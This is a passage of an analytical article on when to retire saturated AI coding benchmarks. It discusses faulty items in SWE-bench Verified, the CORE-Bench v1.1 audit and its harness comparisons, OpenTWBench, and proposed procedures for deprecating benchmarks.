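Faulty items accounted for between 41% and 86% of the best system's failures on Verified, so only somewhere between 3 and 11 of the remaining 19 points were real headroom. That is a good reason to stop using Verified to compare leading models, because a higher score could easily reflect luck or memorization on the faulty items.

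SWE-Bench Pro did worse on this test in July. The record score of 80.3% left 144 of its public items unsolved, and each of OpenAI's two reviews had found more than 144 broken items.

Counting faults this way works best when the faults make correct answers fail. Lax tests don't reduce the headroom, but they let wrong answers pass, and this comparison doesn't count those. A benchmark can therefore do well on the headroom test and still badly overstate what its best systems can do.

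### How small are the differences that matter?

A benchmark that is useless for one decision can still be good enough for another. Suppose a company is choosing between a model that scores 40% on Verified and one that scores 75%. Even if the second model passed all 82 known faulty items and the first passed none, those items would account for only 16.4 points of the gap. The second model would still be clearly better at this kind of task.

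Leading developers were comparing much smaller differences. Latent Space noted that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.1 points lower on Verified than Opus 4.5, a difference of half an item. Mia Glaese, an OpenAI research executive who worked on the original screening, said in the interview that such small changes become meaningless at high scores, and that Verified had started to measure whether an agent could guess a function's name.

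Faulty items can also make a safety threshold unreachable. If a policy required extra precautions once a model solved 90% of Verified, a model that solved every sound item and failed every faulty one would score 83.6% and never trigger them. OpenAI's framework doesn't contain such a rule, but the company uses coding evaluations in its safety decisions. For that purpose, a benchmark that understates ability may need replacing before its scores stop rising.

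### The case for keeping a saturated benchmark

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) criticises dropping a benchmark when the best scores converge, a habit it calls "retire-and-replace". Its example is CORE-Bench Hard, where an agent gets a scientific paper's code and data and has to reproduce the paper's results without setup instructions.

The security researcher Nicholas Carlini brought an agent close to a perfect score after correcting some grading errors by hand. Nadgir and colleagues then examined records of strong agents' runs and found 15 tasks with errors, such as wrong reference answers, and 20 with shortcuts. In some of the latter, an agent could read the answer from an existing file without running the paper's code.

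Weaker agents hadn't got far enough to expose many of these faults. OpenAI's Olivia Watkins made the same point about Verified in the Latent Space interview, saying that it is much easier to find a faulty item by studying a very capable agent's best attempt than by reading the item alone. Benchmarks therefore become easiest to audit around the time developers lose interest in them.

The corrected edition, CORE-Bench v1.1, keeps 29 of the original 45 tasks and adds ten. The best agent solved all 39, and several others missed only one. But Nadgir and colleagues could still distinguish agents by measures other than accuracy. GPT-5.3-Codex scored the same as GPT-5.4 at high reasoning and cost about 60% less. The researchers also ran five agents repeatedly and asked how confident they were in their answers. The agents passed 93% of the time, but their average confidence was 32%, and it didn't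 help to identify the wrong answers.

Changing the harness made the largest difference:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Model developer's own harness | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% | 82.1% |

CORE-Agent was the worst harness for GPT-5.4, 44 points behind OpenAI's own, and the best for Opus 4.6. Reasoning settings varied between some of these runs, and each task is worth 2.6 points, so the smaller gaps could be chance. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but it passed 12 of the 39 tasks in only one of them.

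This is a good argument for auditing a benchmark when it saturates, but a weaker one for keeping the original. Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 of its tasks and changed the grading, so v1.1 is a replacement built from the old tasks, much like SWE-Bench Pro V2. A harder benchmark could also measure cost, reliability and harness effects, and it would separate the best agents by accuracy. The advantage of the old tasks is that people have already checked them against strong agents.

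Nadgir and colleagues also tested whether agents help people reproduce papers. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, with and without GPT-5.4, and took about 2.1 times as long without it. This suggests that once agents can do a task reliably, an experiment with people may be more useful than a harder version of the test. It doesn't show that a saturated benchmark is still useful, because the tasks weren't from CORE-Bench.

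A benchmark can also stay useful for weaker systems. Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, considered Verified saturated at 93.9%, but pointed out in the online discussion *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that any system below that score still had room to improve. The SWE-bench team had meanwhile built new kinds of benchmark, including CodeClash, which gives models goals instead of single tasks.

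*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, supports Press's point. Its items were chosen in August so that the models of the time would score between 46.9% and 74.6%. Seven weeks later, 22 of 108 models scored above that range, and the best reached 91.6%. But the median score was 45.4%, and the test still ranked mid-scoring models correctly. The paper concludes that a benchmark like this soon stops being useful for testing the best models but stays useful longer for the rest.

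Measuring weaker systems still requires sound items, though. Some of Verified's faulty items reject correct answers from any system that doesn't know or guess an unstated detail, so a score of 60% may understate what a cheap model can do. Epoch AI still publishes Verified scores under the label "Flawed", which is a sensible compromise.

### Published procedures

Benchmark makers rarely say in advance when they will withdraw a benchmark. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for withdrawing one and seven reasons to do so. Four concern the benchmark's measurements: saturation, contamination, a high error rate in the items, and unbalanced data that lets a model score well by favouring the most common answer. The other three concern its purpose: the task no longer matters, the benchmark's assumptions no longer hold, or the meaning of its labels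 has changed.

The criteria deliberately have no thresholds and are meant to work like case law, in which earlier decisions guide later ones. This makes sense for a field with so many kinds of test, but two people could apply the criteria to Verified and reach opposite conclusions. The headroom comparison is easier to dispute in detail because it uses numbers.

To withdraw a benchmark, someone assesses it, publishes a report, and notifies its users. The report should give the evidence, a timetable, any alternatives, and advice on how to interpret old scores. The withdrawal can cover the whole benchmark or only the faulty part. If the maintainers have disappeared or refuse to act, a government body or industry group can withdraw it for them, but the maintainers should be able to appeal.

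OpenAI's February announcement met some of these requirements. It gave detailed reasons and named an alternative, but it took effect immediately and offered no advice about old scores. It also described only a few of the 82 faulty items. A full list would have let others recalculate existing scores on the remaining 418 items, wherever the results for each item were public. This partial withdrawal would have dealt with the known faults but not the contamination.

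San Joaquin and colleagues illustrate their report with a fictional withdrawal of the original SWE-bench, announced in May 2025, that recommends SWE-bench Verified as the replacement. Nine months later, OpenAI abandoned Verified because it had some of the same faults.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for documenting evaluations, asks makers to state in advance which events, such as saturation or contamination, will trigger a review. This would make it harder for a company to drop a test because its model had done badly. OpenAI had a similar incentive in July, when it was releasing GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic held the record on SWE-Bench Pro, as The Stack reported. OpenAI's evidence against the benchmark was strong, and Scale AI's repair later confirmed much of it, but a trigger agreed in advance would have removed the doubt about timing.

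An index can also reduce a benchmark's weight gradually. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) weights each benchmark by multiplying measures of how well it separates models, how many models have taken it and how recent those models are. When the best models' scores converge, the benchmark's weight in the combined score falls towards zero, but its old results remain. This avoids abrupt changes but can't detect bad items. A contaminated benchmark will keep its weight if some models have memorised the answers and others haven't, because it will separate them very well.

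### Leaving too late or too early

Using a bad benchmark for too long wastes effort on meaningless differences and can reward developers for training on its quirks. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that companies have little reason to drop a test that makes their models look good. Commercial pressure therefore tends to keep benchmarks in use too long, at least among companies whose models score well on them.

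Withdrawing a benchmark early breaks the record of progress. Scores on SWE-bench Pro can't continue a series of scores on SWE-bench Verified, because the items and conditions are different. Changing the harness can also break the record, even when an evaluator keeps the benchmark. Epoch AI upgraded its harness for Verified in February 2026, which raised scores significantly, and its default graph now shows only results from after the change. SWE-bench likewise warns that results from the first and second major versions of its own harness aren't necessarily comparable.

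The best remedy is to run several old and new models on both versions of the benchmark before withdrawing the first. Epoch AI retested key models after its upgrade. Retesting has to happen soon, because developers eventually withdraw old models and then nobody can test them.

The other danger is adopting a successor that nobody has audited. OpenAI recommended Pro in February because it was harder, more varied and less contaminated. OpenAI did not mention an audit of Pro's tests in the announcement, although faulty tests were one of its two reasons for leaving Verified. CAIS also moved its public dashboard from Verified to Pro to get a clearer signal of progress. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro after four and a half months.

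Engineers could have first reviewed a random sample of 100 Pro items. At two hours per item, the rate in the later repair, the review would have taken only 200 hours and would have been enough to show that Pro had the same kind of problem as the benchmark it was replacing.
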